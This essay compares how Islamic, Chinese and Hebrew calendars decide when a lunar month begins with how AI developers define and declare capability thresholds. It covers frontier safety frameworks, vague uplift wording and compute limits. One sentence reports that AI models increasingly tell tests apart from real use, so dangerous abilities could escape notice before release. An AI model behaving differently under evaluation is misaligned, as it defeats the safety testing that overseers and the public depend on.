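# How to declare an AI capability threshold reached: fixed formula, calculation or observation, compared with fixing the start of the lunar month

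## How lunar months begin and what AI capability thresholds are

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that a developer names in advance, promising stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. A typical threshold is the point where a model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. To apply the promise, someone has to announce whether a model has reached the level. Companies' published policies are often vague about what evidence this determination requires and who may make it.

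Lunar calendars have had a similar problem for centuries. Their months begin at the new moon, but people have never agreed on what counts as a new moon or how to tell when one has come. Many Muslims start the month when someone sees the crescent, and others when astronomers calculate that it is due. The Chinese calendar uses a computed event that nobody can see. The Hebrew calendar follows fixed arithmetic, regardless of the moon's actual position. Nobody seems to have compared these practices with AI policy in print. The comparison is only an analogy that fails in places, and each step of it needs testing.

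### Why a month has 29 or 30 days

The time from one new moon to the next averages about 29.53 days. Individual months differ from that by hours, mostly because the moon's speed varies along its elliptical orbit. The U.S. Naval Observatory's *Dates of Primary Phases of the Moon* lists the new moons of 2026 to the minute. By that table, the month that began on 15 June lasted just under 29 days and 7 hours, and the one that began on 9 November lasted just under 29 days and 18 hours. A calendar needs whole days, so its lunar months have either 29 or 30 days, and 30-day months are slightly more common.

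The moment in the table is the conjunction, also called the astronomical new moon, when the moon passes between the earth and the sun. Nobody can see the moon then, because its sunlit half faces away from the earth and it stands in the sun's glare. (A solar eclipse is the exception: the moon shows up as a black disc, as it did on 12 August 2026.)

After conjunction the moon moves away from the sun by about half a degree an hour, and a thin lit edge turns toward the earth. An observer can see it only after the sun has set and before the moon does. Twelve hours after conjunction the gap is only about six degrees, so the moon sets within minutes after the sun, while the sky is still bright. According to The Old Farmer's Almanac's *What Is a New Moon?*, the first slim crescent appears a day or two after the new moon.

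Visibility also depends on the observer's location. The sun sets later further west, so the moon is older when observers there look for it on the same evening. In September, the moon's path as seen from northern Europe makes such a shallow angle with the western horizon that even a moon well clear of the sun stays very low.

### Sighting, calculation and fixed arithmetic

Sighting (*ru'yah* in Arabic) goes back to an instruction that Muslims attribute to Muhammad. New Lines Magazine's *Ramadan and Eid’s Crescent Wars* reproduces the instruction, which is to begin the fast on seeing the crescent, end it on seeing the next one, and complete thirty days if the sky is cloudy. So people look for the crescent on the evening of the 29th. If the authorities accept a reported sighting, the new month begins. If they don't, the old month gets a thirtieth day and the new one follows, whether or not anyone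 sees the crescent the next evening. Officials examine witnesses differently in different countries.

The thirty-day rule also works with calculation in place of observers. On 17 February 2026 Muis, Singapore's Islamic religious council, published the *Announcement by Mufti for the month of Ramadan 1447H/2026 for Singapore*. The mufti gave the old month thirty days because, by calculation, the moon had set four minutes before the sun. According to the U.S. Naval Observatory's table, conjunction came at 8:01 p.m. Singapore time that day, after sunset.

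Calculation (*hisab*) starts an Islamic month from the computed positions of the sun and moon. Some authorities want to know whether anyone could see the crescent, which astronomers predict using numerical visibility criteria. Saudi Arabia's civil calendar, the Umm al-Qura, uses a much looser test. According to Utrecht University's *ummalqura rules*, the current rule starts the new month the next day if, on the 29th, conjunction comes before sunset and the moon sets after the sun at Mecca, even if the moon is barely above the horizon at sunset. In about 75% of months, nobody in Saudi Arabia could see the crescent with the naked eye on the first evening, so the calculated month usually starts before a sighted one could.

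The Chinese calendar also depends on calculation, but it starts each month on the day of conjunction, in Chinese time, regardless of when the crescent becomes visible.

New Lines Magazine makes the common mistake of describing the Hebrew calendar as working the same way. The Hebrew calendar uses the *molad*, an average new moon calculated by adding a constant interval to the previous one. Because real lunar months vary in length, the molad can fall more than half a day from the true conjunction.

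### The new moon of 11 September 2026

Conjunction occurred on Friday 11 September 2026 at 03:27 Universal Time, according to the U.S. Naval Observatory. The new month then began on four different dates.

| Calendar or authority | Basis | First day of the month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese calendar | Day of conjunction in Chinese time | Friday 11 September |
| Hebrew calendar | Fixed arithmetic (molad) | Saturday 12 September |
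| Saudi civil calendar | Calculation: conjunction and moonset at Mecca | Saturday 12 September |
| Egypt, astronomers | Calculation | Saturday 12 September |
| Egypt, religious authority | Sighting | Sunday 13 September |
| United Arab Emirates | Scientific data about sighting | Sunday 13 September |
| Morocco | Sighting | Sunday 13 September |
| Mauritania | Sighting | Sunday 13 September |
| Pakistan | Sighting | Monday 14 September |
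| Britain, observers' panel | Sighting | Monday 14 September |

The Chinese case is simple. Conjunction fell at 11:27 in the morning in China, so the eighth month began that same day.

In the Hebrew calendar this month was Tishrei, which opens the Jewish year 5787. Its molad fell at about 9 p.m. on Friday in Jerusalem mean time, some fifteen hours after the real conjunction. Because the Hebrew day begins in the evening, this difference moved the new moon from Friday to Saturday. The month began at sunset on Friday the 11th, and its first daylight was on Saturday the 12th. If Hebrew months started on the day of the astronomical new moon, the Jewish new year would have come a day earlier.

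The new Islamic month was Rabi al-Thani 1448, the fourth of the year. In the Saudi environment ministry's daily press digest, *الملف الصحفي* (2026), 8 September is the 26th of the preceding month, so 11 September was the 29th, the evening that decides when the new month starts. Conjunction had occurred that morning. The moon was twelve hours old at sunset and, by a rough calculation, set several minutes after the sun at Mecca. Both Saudi conditions were therefore met, and under the rule the month began on Saturday the 12th, although the moon was too young and too low to see with the naked eye.

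In Egypt, calculation and observation gave different dates. At the end of August, Ragheb (2026), in *الحسابات الفلكية* ("Astronomical calculations"), reported that the month would start on the 12th by calculation. On the evening of the 11th, Dar al-Ifta, the country's Islamic advisory body, announced that it had no established sighting, and the month began on the 13th, as Ali reported in *دار الإفتاء* (2026). The Emirati fatwa council also chose the 13th, deciding on the 11th after reviewing data on the sighting of the crescent with scientific centres, according to Ata (2026), in *150 days to Ramadan?*. The Egyptian astronomers and the Emirati council both relied on science but chose dates a day apart, presumably because the council considered whether anyone could see the crescent and the astronomers' date did not depend on that.

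Pakistan and Britain were already a day behind before anyone looked for the crescent, because their previous month had started later. Their 29th fell on 12 September. Pakistan's space agency, SUPARCO, expected the moon to be about 34 and a half hours old at sunset that evening and to set 39 minutes after the sun on the coast. According to Dunya News' *Rabiul Sani likely to being on September 13 in Pakistan* (2026), the agency thought people on the coast might see the crescent with the naked eye if the weather was clear, and that observers elsewhere would need telescopes. It gave 13 September as the likely start of the new month. The article puts conjunction at 8:27 p.m. Pakistan time, but the moon's stated age confirms that it was 8:27 a.m.

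The decision belonged to Pakistan's Central Ruet-e-Hilal Committee, the national moon-sighting body, which needed a witness and could not accept a forecast instead. It asked for testimony from across the country and received none that it could accept, according to Aaj TV's *پاکستان میں ربیع الثانی کا چاند نظر آیا یا نہیں! اعلان ہوگیا* (2026), so the month began on the 14th. Express News' *ملک بھر میں ربیع الثانی کا چاند نظر نہیں آیا* (2026) adds that no testimony came even from places with a clear sky. This is consistent with SUPARCO's forecast, which said only that the crescent might be visible to the naked eye on the coast.

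On the same evening, Mauritania's committee did accept that people had seen the crescent, and it began the month on the 13th, as Bleile reported in *اللجنة الوطنية للأهلة تعلن غدا الأحد فاتح شهر ربيع الثاني* (2026). Mauritania's location helped, because the sun sets there more than five hours later than in Pakistan, and by then the moon was nearly forty hours old.

The moon's age alone did not make the crescent visible in Britain. On the 12th the moon there was almost as old as Mauritania's, but none of the observers whose reports appear in ICOUK's *Crescent Moon Visibility of Rabi-ul Thani/Akhir 1448 AH* (2026) saw it. Thick cloud covered Blackburn. One observer in Reading put the moon at 0.6 degrees above the horizon at sunset, and in York it set at almost the same time as the sun. The scholars on the panel gave the old month 30 days and started the new one on the 14th. On the 13th an observer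 in Bolton saw the crescent well before sunset, with binoculars and with the naked eye.

All of these authorities could look up the time of the same conjunction, and the Egyptian and American figures for it differ by one minute. They disagreed about which event should start a month, what evidence was sufficient, and, in some cases, what the current date was.

### What a capability threshold commits a developer to

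AI companies set out their capability thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will find and limit catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. The core of such a framework is an if-then commitment that if a model has a certain ability, certain safeguards must be in place. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve frameworks that companies published after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024.

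Stelling and colleagues take their ideal version from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The company first states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then picks a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard for its safeguards. Once the sign passes a set level, the safeguards must meet the standard. The safeguards might be security against theft of the model, filters on its inputs and outputs, or monitoring of how people use it. If the company can't meet the standard, it stops developing or deploying the model until it can. The threshold should also be some way below the point of real danger, because new abilities can arrive unexpectedly.

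Most thresholds concern a few areas of risk. One is help with biological and chemical weapons, which companies often group with radiological and nuclear weapons under the abbreviation CBRN. Another is cyberattacks, where a model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems for people who could not do it themselves, or do so much faster than experts can. A third is automated AI research, which could be dangerous even without an attacker. A model that does the work of AI researchers could speed up progress until people can no longer check what they are building. Anthropic's threshold in this area covers AI that could replace its researchers or that doubles the pace of AI progress.

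The twelve companies, none of them Chinese, are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. The list may well be longer by late 2026, because California's SB-53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have to supply one to the EU's AI Office.

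Stelling and colleagues scored these documents from twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Thresholds fall under risk analysis and evaluation, which was the weakest part. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion there would still get only 39%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and they tended to use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

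These grades measure what the documents promise against a demanding standard, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents. But vague wording matters a good deal for deciding whether a threshold has been reached. Much of it lets the company use its own judgment ("may consider", "as appropriate"), and the documents often leave unclear who has the final decision or a veto. SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, but according to Stelling and colleagues, the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation.

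Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Nobody had shown that a model could do this. Applying a threshold's safeguards on those grounds is precautionary activation, which differs from determining that a model has crossed the threshold.

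The start of a lunar month is much easier to get right than the point at which an AI reaches a capability threshold. The moon returns every month, so a calendar that starts a day late can be corrected at the next crescent, and the moon looks the same whether or not anyone is watching. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. There is also no equivalent of an almanac for AI abilities that every party accepts. Even with an almanac for the moon, Egypt's astronomers and its religious authority began the same month a day apart. For AI, what should count as reaching a threshold, and who should decide?

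## Saying exactly what event counts

A calendar rule can treat the sighting of the crescent as the event that starts the month, or as evidence that some other event has started it. Better evidence, such as an accurate calculation, can replace the sighting only in the second case. Muslim jurists have argued about this for more than a thousand years. Whoever drafts an AI threshold has to make the same choice about test results, which can be either the event that counts as reaching the threshold or evidence that the model has the capability.

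### The disputed hadiths

Both sides argue from the same few hadiths, reports of what Muhammad said and did. Moosa (1998) translates the main ones in *Shaykh Ahmad Shakir and the Adoption of a Scientifically-Based Lunar Calendar*. The best known is the instruction to fast on seeing the crescent, and to complete thirty days if the sky is cloudy. In another version, Muhammad forbids his followers to fast until they see the crescent. If it is hidden, his instruction is *uqduru lahu*, which Moosa translates as "calculate it" but which can also mean "estimate it" or "complete it". In a third hadith, Muhammad says, "We are an unlettered community. We do not write or calculate," and shows with his hands that a month has 29 or 30 days.

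Most jurists have taken "estimate it" as another way of saying "complete thirty days". Ibn Surayj, who died in 918, thought Muhammad was telling people who knew astronomy to calculate where the moon was, and everyone else to count thirty days. Even he allowed calculation only when the moon was out of sight.

### Sighting as the cause of the month

The Fiqh Council of North America decided in 2006 to set Ramadan by calculation. Al-Madina's *An Islamic Legal Analysis of the Astronomical Determination* (2007) replies to that decision and sets out the traditional case at length.

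The case rests on a distinction between two kinds of legal cause. An *illah* is a reason that people can understand, and the rule lapses when the reason no longer applies. A *sabab*, in the narrower sense used here, is a trigger that God has set, and nobody can work out why it creates the duty. For example, the noon prayer falls due when the sun passes its highest point, and no one can deduce why. Al-Madina classes sighting as a *sabab*. On this view, God made the month of fasting begin when people see the crescent, so no scholar may substitute another event, just as no scholar may move Ramadan to a cooler season because summer fasts are hard.

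Much of the support for requiring a sighting comes from the report's wording. "Do not fast until you sight the crescent" rules out any other trigger, and the Arabic word for the crescent, *hilal*, means something visible, which the conjunction isn't. The order to "estimate it" applies only when something hides the crescent. Even then, Ibn Umar, the companion of Muhammad who passed on the report, fasted the next day as a precaution instead of calculating.

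Jurists who respected astronomy held the same view. Al-Subki, a fourteenth-century judge in Damascus, rejected testimony of any sighting that calculation showed to be impossible. But as New Lines Magazine recounts, he also held that calculation shows only that people could see the crescent, while the law requires an actual sighting. A century later, Ibn Hajar pointed out that Muhammad told people to count thirty days for the month if the night was cloudy, though he could have told them to ask the experts. He thought this rule put everyone on an equal footing and prevented quarrels.

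### Sighting as the means then available

Ahmad Shakir, an Egyptian judge and hadith scholar, made the opposing case in a 1939 treatise. That year Egypt celebrated the Festival of Sacrifice on Monday, Saudi Arabia on Tuesday and Muslims in Bombay on Wednesday. Shakir was not a liberal, and he had earlier opposed rejecting sightings that astronomy showed to be impossible, a much milder proposal than his own.

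Shakir argued that the early Arabs had no reliable astronomy, so they couldn't have followed an order to calculate. The hadith about an unlettered community gives this as the reason for relying on sight. In Islamic law, a rule based on a reason lapses when that reason no longer holds. By the time Shakir wrote, Egypt had a good observatory, and radio and telegraph could spread its results, so he concluded that Muslims were obliged to use calculation. Only people who couldn't get this information should still look for the crescent. He thought the old commentators had understood the hadith's words correctly but were wrong to apply them to people who could calculate. Moosa mentions an allegation that Shakir privately described the treatise as a way to stimulate debate, but the treatise stayed in circulation.

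Al-Muti'i, a grand mufti of Egypt, had already argued that the duty to fast comes from the month's arrival, not from anyone seeing it. Otherwise, people in places where the sun or moon stays out of view for part of the year would have no duty to fast or pray. In 1986 the jurist Mustafa al-Zarqa tried to persuade the Islamic Fiqh Academy, an international body of jurists, to adopt a calculated calendar. The Academy accepted astronomy only as an aid and kept sighting mandatory.

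A more recent version, Akram Nadwi's *Sighting the Crescent*, treats the start of the month as a matter of language and social convention. After thirty days nobody needs to look for the crescent, because everyone knows the month is over. Nadwi thinks an astronomer's knowledge of the conjunction is just as certain. Muslims have also replaced the weights and measures of Muhammad's time, even though the prohibition of usury depends on them, and they pray by calculated timetables instead of watching the sun.

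The traditional side has answers to most of these arguments. According to Al-Madina, the hadith about an unlettered community contains no "therefore" and no command. If it explains anything, it explains why months have 29 or 30 days, which literacy can't change. The two texts that supporters of calculation rely on most also conflict, because if "estimate it" means "calculate", Muhammad told people who couldn't calculate to do so. Ibn Surayj's distinction between two audiences would resolve that conflict, but not the first objection. On prayer times, no text forbids people from praying before they see the sun set. IslamQA's *Sighting the moon not following astronomical calculations* adds that God knew how far astronomy would advance and still tied the fast to sighting. Akram Nadwi's point about the thirtieth day is weak for a similar reason, since the original instruction includes the thirty-day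 count.

The traditional side seems to have the better case on the wording. Shakir's argument also has a gap, because he defended only one of his two changes. The spread of literacy was his reason for replacing eyesight with calculation, but it is no reason to change the event that starts the month from the visible crescent to conjunction. Ibn Daqiq al-Id, who died in 1302, had kept the method separate from the event. He rejected conjunction because it starts the month a day or two before people could see the crescent. But he held that people must fast if calculation showed that the crescent was there and only cloud hid it. He compared them to a prisoner in an underground vault, who must fast once he works out that Ramadan has come.

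By keeping the old event, this middle position loses much of the certainty that made calculation attractive. Astronomers can calculate conjunction almost perfectly, but they can only estimate whether someone will see a thin crescent.

The event Shakir chose isn't entirely clear either. In Moosa's translation, the true month begins on the night when the crescent "wanes after sunset", even for a moment. Moosa takes this to mean conjunction, but it could also mean that the moon sets after the sun, which is a separate event. Both are criteria in the Saudi civil calendar.

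### Three ways to define a capability threshold

A developer can define a threshold as an effect in the world, an ability of the model, or a score on a named test. Thresholds of all three kinds exist for biological weapons.

Google DeepMind uses an effect. Its threshold, which Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, quote alongside those of Anthropic and OpenAI, is help to attackers with low to medium resources that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". To make this kind of definition measurable, Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm from each route of attack as

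*expected harm = N × P × h*

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the harm from a success. The model's contribution is the total with AI minus the total without it. Much of this has nothing to do with the model itself. It depends on how many people want to attack, how good the defences are and who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues therefore multiply the result by a factor for access, which is 1 if the public can use the model through the company's servers, lower if access is restricted, and possibly higher if anyone can download it. The same model can be over the threshold when it is public and under it when only the company's staff use it. For biology they found too little evidence to propose a number.

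OpenAI's "High" threshold is the ability to give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. A model can have this ability even if nobody outside the company ever uses it.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sets the threshold for hazardous biological knowledge at a score of 55% on a composite of named tests, and most of the models it covers exceed that. The composite includes how often a model refuses harmful questions, so a developer could change the score by changing how often the model refuses, without changing what it knows.

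If the threshold is a score, the test result is itself the event, as the sighting is for Al-Madina. If it is an ability, the test result is evidence of the event, and a poor result may mean only that the testers failed to get the model's best work, much like Ibn Daqiq al-Id's crescent behind a cloud. If it is an effect, even perfect knowledge of the model's abilities isn't enough to tell whether the threshold has been reached, because that also depends on what people do with those abilities. There is no parallel to this in fixing the start of the lunar month.

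The comparison also fails on authority. A believer can accept a trigger without knowing the reason for it, because God set it. An AI company can't ask for the same. People accept its threshold because they think it tracks a danger, and if it stops tracking that danger, they have good reason to set it aside even if the wording is clear.

### One model, two answers

Anthropic faced this problem in April 2026 with the model Claude Opus 4.7. The company's policy had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covered help for people with basic technical backgrounds. The upper one, CB-2, covered significant help for more capable attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

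According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic conceded in the system card for Opus 4.7, the safety report released with the model, that it met the wording of CB-2 taken "at face value", as did "many models already". But Anthropic called this "a very literal reading" that didn't match the risks its policy was about, and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

Anthropic may well have been right about the danger, since "significant help" to a team of experts could cover a lot of ordinary scientific assistance. But an outsider who took the published threshold literally would have reached the opposite conclusion. More testing wouldn't have settled the disagreement, because Anthropic and the outsider could agree completely about what the model could do. Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold on 26 May "to better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic treats a later model,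 Claude Opus 5, as having the CB-1 abilities but not those of CB-2.

Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed the lower threshold, CB-1, because the wording was too loose. Earlier versions of the policy had named in advance the evaluations that would show a model had passed a threshold. The April version instead called for "a compelling argument" that the model didn't significantly raise the likelihood of catastrophe.

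### How precise the published thresholds are

Most companies' thresholds are no clearer. Eight of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded scored 10% or less on quantitative thresholds. A typical example is "meaningful uplift", which means help that makes a real difference to an attacker but doesn't specify how much difference is meaningful. Companies scored higher on describing thresholds in words, but the top three, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, got only 50%. Anthropic's grades are for its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced.

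OpenAI is a partial exception. It defines one threshold for AI self-improvement as a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. An outsider could begin to check that, but someone would first have to define "generation".

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, found the same vagueness in thresholds for cyberattacks. The table gives the main terms from the wordings they collected. The entry for Google DeepMind's baseline comes from Anterola and colleagues.

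| Company | How much help | To whom | Compared with what |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | "Material uplift" | Someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of cyberattacks | Other public research and tools |
| Google DeepMind | "Sufficient uplift" | Not stated | Attacks without generative AI |
| Microsoft, high level | "Meaningful uplift" | A low- to medium-skilled attacker | Not stated |
| OpenAI, high level | Removes "existing bottlenecks" | Not stated | Not stated |
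| Magic | Costs at least ten times lower | An expert attacker | The same work without the model |
| Meta | "Significantly less" cost, or a short time | Not stated; the attack is automated | Black-market prices |

The most obvious problem is in the second column, where two people can reasonably read "material" differently. Magic's tenfold reduction is much better because it is a number. OpenAI once had a number too, a more than twofold gain in productivity on key cyber tasks, but later dropped it.

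It matters just as much whose ability the model raises. A model may help an expert much more than a novice, because the novice can't tell good advice from bad. It may also help the novice more, by teaching them what the expert already knows. Jackson and colleagues warn that a company that doesn't specify the user may test without experts and underestimate the risk.

The same model can cross a threshold or fall short of it depending on the baseline. Many companies compare a new model with AI that is already available. Each model may then add only a little to the one before, so that none ever crosses the threshold, while the total help available to an attacker keeps growing. OpenAI avoids this in its biological threshold by fixing the baseline at the tools available in 2021, although the comparison will become harder to run as those tools go out of use.

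The model's tools also matter, because a language model that can only answer questions can do less than the same model with software that lets it run programs, search the web and keep working for days. OpenAI specifies a "tool-augmented model" in its highest cyber threshold. According to Jackson and colleagues, companies often don't make clear whether they are assessing the model alone or the model in its surroundings.

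Jackson and colleagues also object to yes-or-no cut-offs and would prefer probabilities. Probabilities would represent uncertainty more accurately, but a company would still need a cut-off, because it has to decide at what probability to add safeguards.

A company can also leave a whole category undefined. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 described a worrying level of cyber ability but put off setting a threshold, and the version of February 2026 dropped the category. Anterola and colleagues report that in April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 out of 10 attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 out of 10. OpenAI classed its model as High and applied the corresponding safeguards. Anthropic's stronger model triggered nothing in its policy, which had no cyber threshold.

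### A test for the drafter

Before publishing a threshold, a drafter can test whether two careful people could agree on what would count as reaching it, even if they disagree about whether it has been reached. "A trustworthy witness saw the crescent after sunset on the 29th" comes close to passing this test, though people may disagree about whether a particular witness is trustworthy. Anthropic's old CB-2 wording fails because Anthropic and a literal reader drew opposite conclusions from the same abilities. A threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress fails until someone specifies how to measure that pace.

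Part of this work has already been done for biological threats. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) breaks the companies' wording into three sets of criteria that cover who may take part in a trial, which threats count, and how to judge the model's contribution. Participants draw up attack plans with or without the model, and experts grade the plans. The model's help counts as material if the difference between the groups is statistically significant and "of meaningful magnitude". The last phrase is still vague, and a drafter would have to replace it with a number.

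A precise enough threshold might be that people with a science degree but no laboratory training, using a web browser and the model with its refusals removed, write plans that a panel of experts judges workable at least twice as often as plans written by similar people with only the browser. Careful readers could still disagree about whether "twice as often" is the right threshold, or whether a particular trial was well run, but they would be looking for the same result.

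## Fixing a formula in advance

Even a trial as tightly specified as that needs experts to grade the plans and someone to decide whether the trial was sound, but a fixed formula needs neither. People agree on the rule beforehand, its inputs leave no room for judgement, and anyone who can do the arithmetic gets the same answer. The Hebrew calendar has worked this way for about a thousand years. The closest equivalent in AI policy is a limit on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model.

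### The arithmetic of the Hebrew calendar

Each molad comes 29 days, 12 hours and 793 parts after the one before. An hour has 1,080 parts, so a part lasts three and a third seconds. The count starts from a molad in 3761 BCE, 5 hours and 204 parts into a Monday. For this purpose the Hebrew day begins at 6 p.m. the evening before, so the starting molad fell at 11:11 p.m. on the Sunday. That time comes from running the arithmetic back to the first year of the traditional era of creation, and nobody observed the new moon itself.

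Twelve lunar months fall about 11 days short of a solar year. To keep the festivals in their seasons, the calendar adds a thirteenth month in years 3, 6, 8, 11, 14, 17 and 19 of each 19-year cycle.

With these numbers anyone can work out the molad of Tishrei, the month that opens the year. Only the weekday and the hour matter, so the calculation leaves out whole weeks. A month then adds 1 day, 12 hours and 793 parts, an ordinary year adds 4 days, 8 hours and 876 parts, a leap year adds 5 days, 21 hours and 589 parts, and a full cycle adds 2 days, 16 hours and 595 parts. When the year 5787 began in September 2026, 5,786 years had passed, made up of 304 full cycles and ten more years, three of them leap years.

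| Step | Days | Hours | Parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting value | 2 | 5 | 204 |
| 304 cycles | 5 | 15 | 520 |
| 7 ordinary years | 2 | 13 | 732 |
| 3 leap years | 3 | 16 | 687 |
| Total without whole weeks | 7 | 2 | 1,063 |

Day 7 is Saturday, which in the formula began at 6 p.m. on Friday 11 September. The molad came two hours and 1,063 parts later, at 8:59 p.m. Jerusalem mean time. The true conjunction in the U.S. Naval Observatory's table was at 5:48 a.m. that Friday, also in Jerusalem mean time, so the molad was 15 hours and 11 minutes late.

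Four rules can postpone the new year past the day of its molad, and in about six years out of ten they do. One bars the new year from falling on a Sunday, Wednesday or Friday. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Calendar*, the main purpose is to keep the Day of Atonement from falling on a Friday or Sunday, next to the Sabbath, and to keep Hoshana Rabba, the seventh day of Sukkot, from falling on the Sabbath. Under another rule, a molad at noon or later moves the new year to the next day, or to the day after that if the next day is barred. The remaining two rules keep ordinary years between 353 and 355 days long and leap years between 383 and 385. Without them, an ordinary year could have 356 days or a leap year only 382.

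None of the four rules applied to 5787. Its molad fell on a Saturday, well before noon, and the year began that day, 12 September. The next year's molad comes at about 6:32 p.m. on Thursday 30 September 2027, which already counts as Friday, so the new year is postponed to Saturday 2 October.

The weekday rule also means that the fifteen-hour error made no difference in 2026. The exact conjunction fell on a Friday, which is barred, so applying the Hebrew rules to it would still have given Saturday.

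Before the formula, a court in the land of Israel began each month after questioning witnesses. According to Jewish Virtual Library, the court sometimes sped up or prolonged its proceedings to keep festivals, especially the Day of Atonement, from falling next to the Sabbath. The formula achieves much the same result with a rule that anyone can read and that works the same way every year. So a formula can serve people's interests if they decide beforehand which ones to include.

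### How far the formula drifts

The formula's month averages 29 days, 12 hours, 44 minutes and 3.33 seconds, about half a second longer than the real average, which ends in 2.84 seconds. That difference adds up to an hour in about six hundred years, so the cumulative effect can't be negligible for hundreds of millennia, as Jewish Virtual Library describes it. The molad already runs more than two hours late on average. The mean and true conjunctions can differ by roughly 14 hours at most, and the added lateness is how the gap in September 2026 could exceed that.

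The Hebrew calendar drifts faster against the sun. Nineteen Hebrew years average 6,939 days, 16 hours and 33 minutes, about two hours and seven minutes more than nineteen solar years. The calendar therefore falls a day further behind the seasons about every 216 years, and Passover has moved about eight days later since the fourth century.

According to the Jewish Virtual Library, the calendar's makers ignored this error because they thought it would stay small for a long time, and they expected a system based on true positions and observation to replace theirs eventually, but none has.

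### The dispute of 921

A formula brings agreement only if everyone has the same one. In 921 Aaron ben Meir, who led the Jews of Palestine, announced on the Mount of Olives that Heshvan and Kislev, the two months whose length can vary, would both have 29 days that year. This put the coming Passover on a Sunday. The Babylonian authorities gave both months 30 days, which put Passover on the following Tuesday, as San Diego Jewish World's *The Sage of Israel vs. the Rabbis of Babylonia* recounts. Saadia Gaon, a leading Jewish scholar of the age, argued the Babylonian case.

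Ben Meir and the Babylonians both calculated, but they differed over when a molad counts as late. The Babylonians counted it as late from noon onwards. According to Shulchan Aruch Harav, a website on Jewish law, Ben Meir had a tradition that it was late only from 642 parts (a little under 36 minutes) after noon.

The molad that divided them was for the year 4684, still two years away. It would fall on a Saturday in autumn 923, 237 parts (13 minutes) after noon. By Ben Meir's rule that was early enough for the new year to begin the same day. By the Babylonian rule it was too late, and because the new year could not begin on a Sunday, it had to wait until Monday. Waiting would have stretched the year before, 4683, to 356 days. The Babylonians therefore started 4683 on a Thursday instead of a Tuesday, which made 4682 two days longer. Only Heshvan and Kislev could take the extra days, and both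 months come before Passover, so Passover in 922 fell two days later.

*The Jewish calendar controversy of 921/2 CE* (Stern, 2019) describes how the communities kept Passover and other festivals on different dates for two years. A Karaite writer reported that the people of Babylonia split into seven groups. The Karaites were Jews who rejected rabbinic tradition and looked for the moon themselves. His account appears in the Posen Library as *Narrative of the Calendar Controversy*. He thought the quarrel showed that Jews should adopt the Karaite calendar, so he had good reason to exaggerate the confusion.

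Observation could not have settled the matter, because the molad is only an average and a cutoff half an hour before or after noon corresponds to nothing in the sky. The noon rule did once have a reason. According to an editor's note in Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Sanctification of the New Month*, the calendar laws of the medieval jurist Maimonides, the month depended in principle on seeing the moon, which appears only some hours after conjunction. But near Jerusalem in early autumn that delay ranges from 20 to 72 hours, which gives no reason to prefer noon to 12:36.

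The dispute was also about authority. The introduction to Posen Library's *Letter on the Calendar Controversy*, which contains part of Ben Meir's argument, places the dispute within a wider struggle between the Babylonian and Palestinian academies. The Babylonian rule won general acceptance, and the calendar still uses it.

### Compute as a formula for AI

Training compute is easy to estimate for a language model. The usual approximation is

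*operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and the tokens are the pieces of text in its training data. A developer knows both before training starts. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, rank compute as the cheapest of their three indicators of what a model can do, and also the least faithful.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The company has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will. To get an exception, it has to argue that specific characteristics of the model mean it poses no such risk. Commission officials use their judgement to accept or reject the argument, and they can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

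California's SB-53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and gives developers no comparable way to argue that a particular model is harmless. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York uses the same compute threshold. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) credit the Californian law with inspiring those of New York and Illinois. They also list the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

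The count of operations is more open to dispute than it seems. Under the EU's law, it includes the compute used to make synthetic training data (text written by another model). California's definition mentions fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other changes to a model, but not synthetic data. What counts as a single operation also differs between chips. Two people counting in good faith could therefore put the same model on opposite sides of a threshold, as Saadia and Ben Meir did with the same molad. Such cases should be rare, because models differ in compute by factors of ten or more, but a sharp cut-off will eventually produce one.

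### Lines that cover too much and too little

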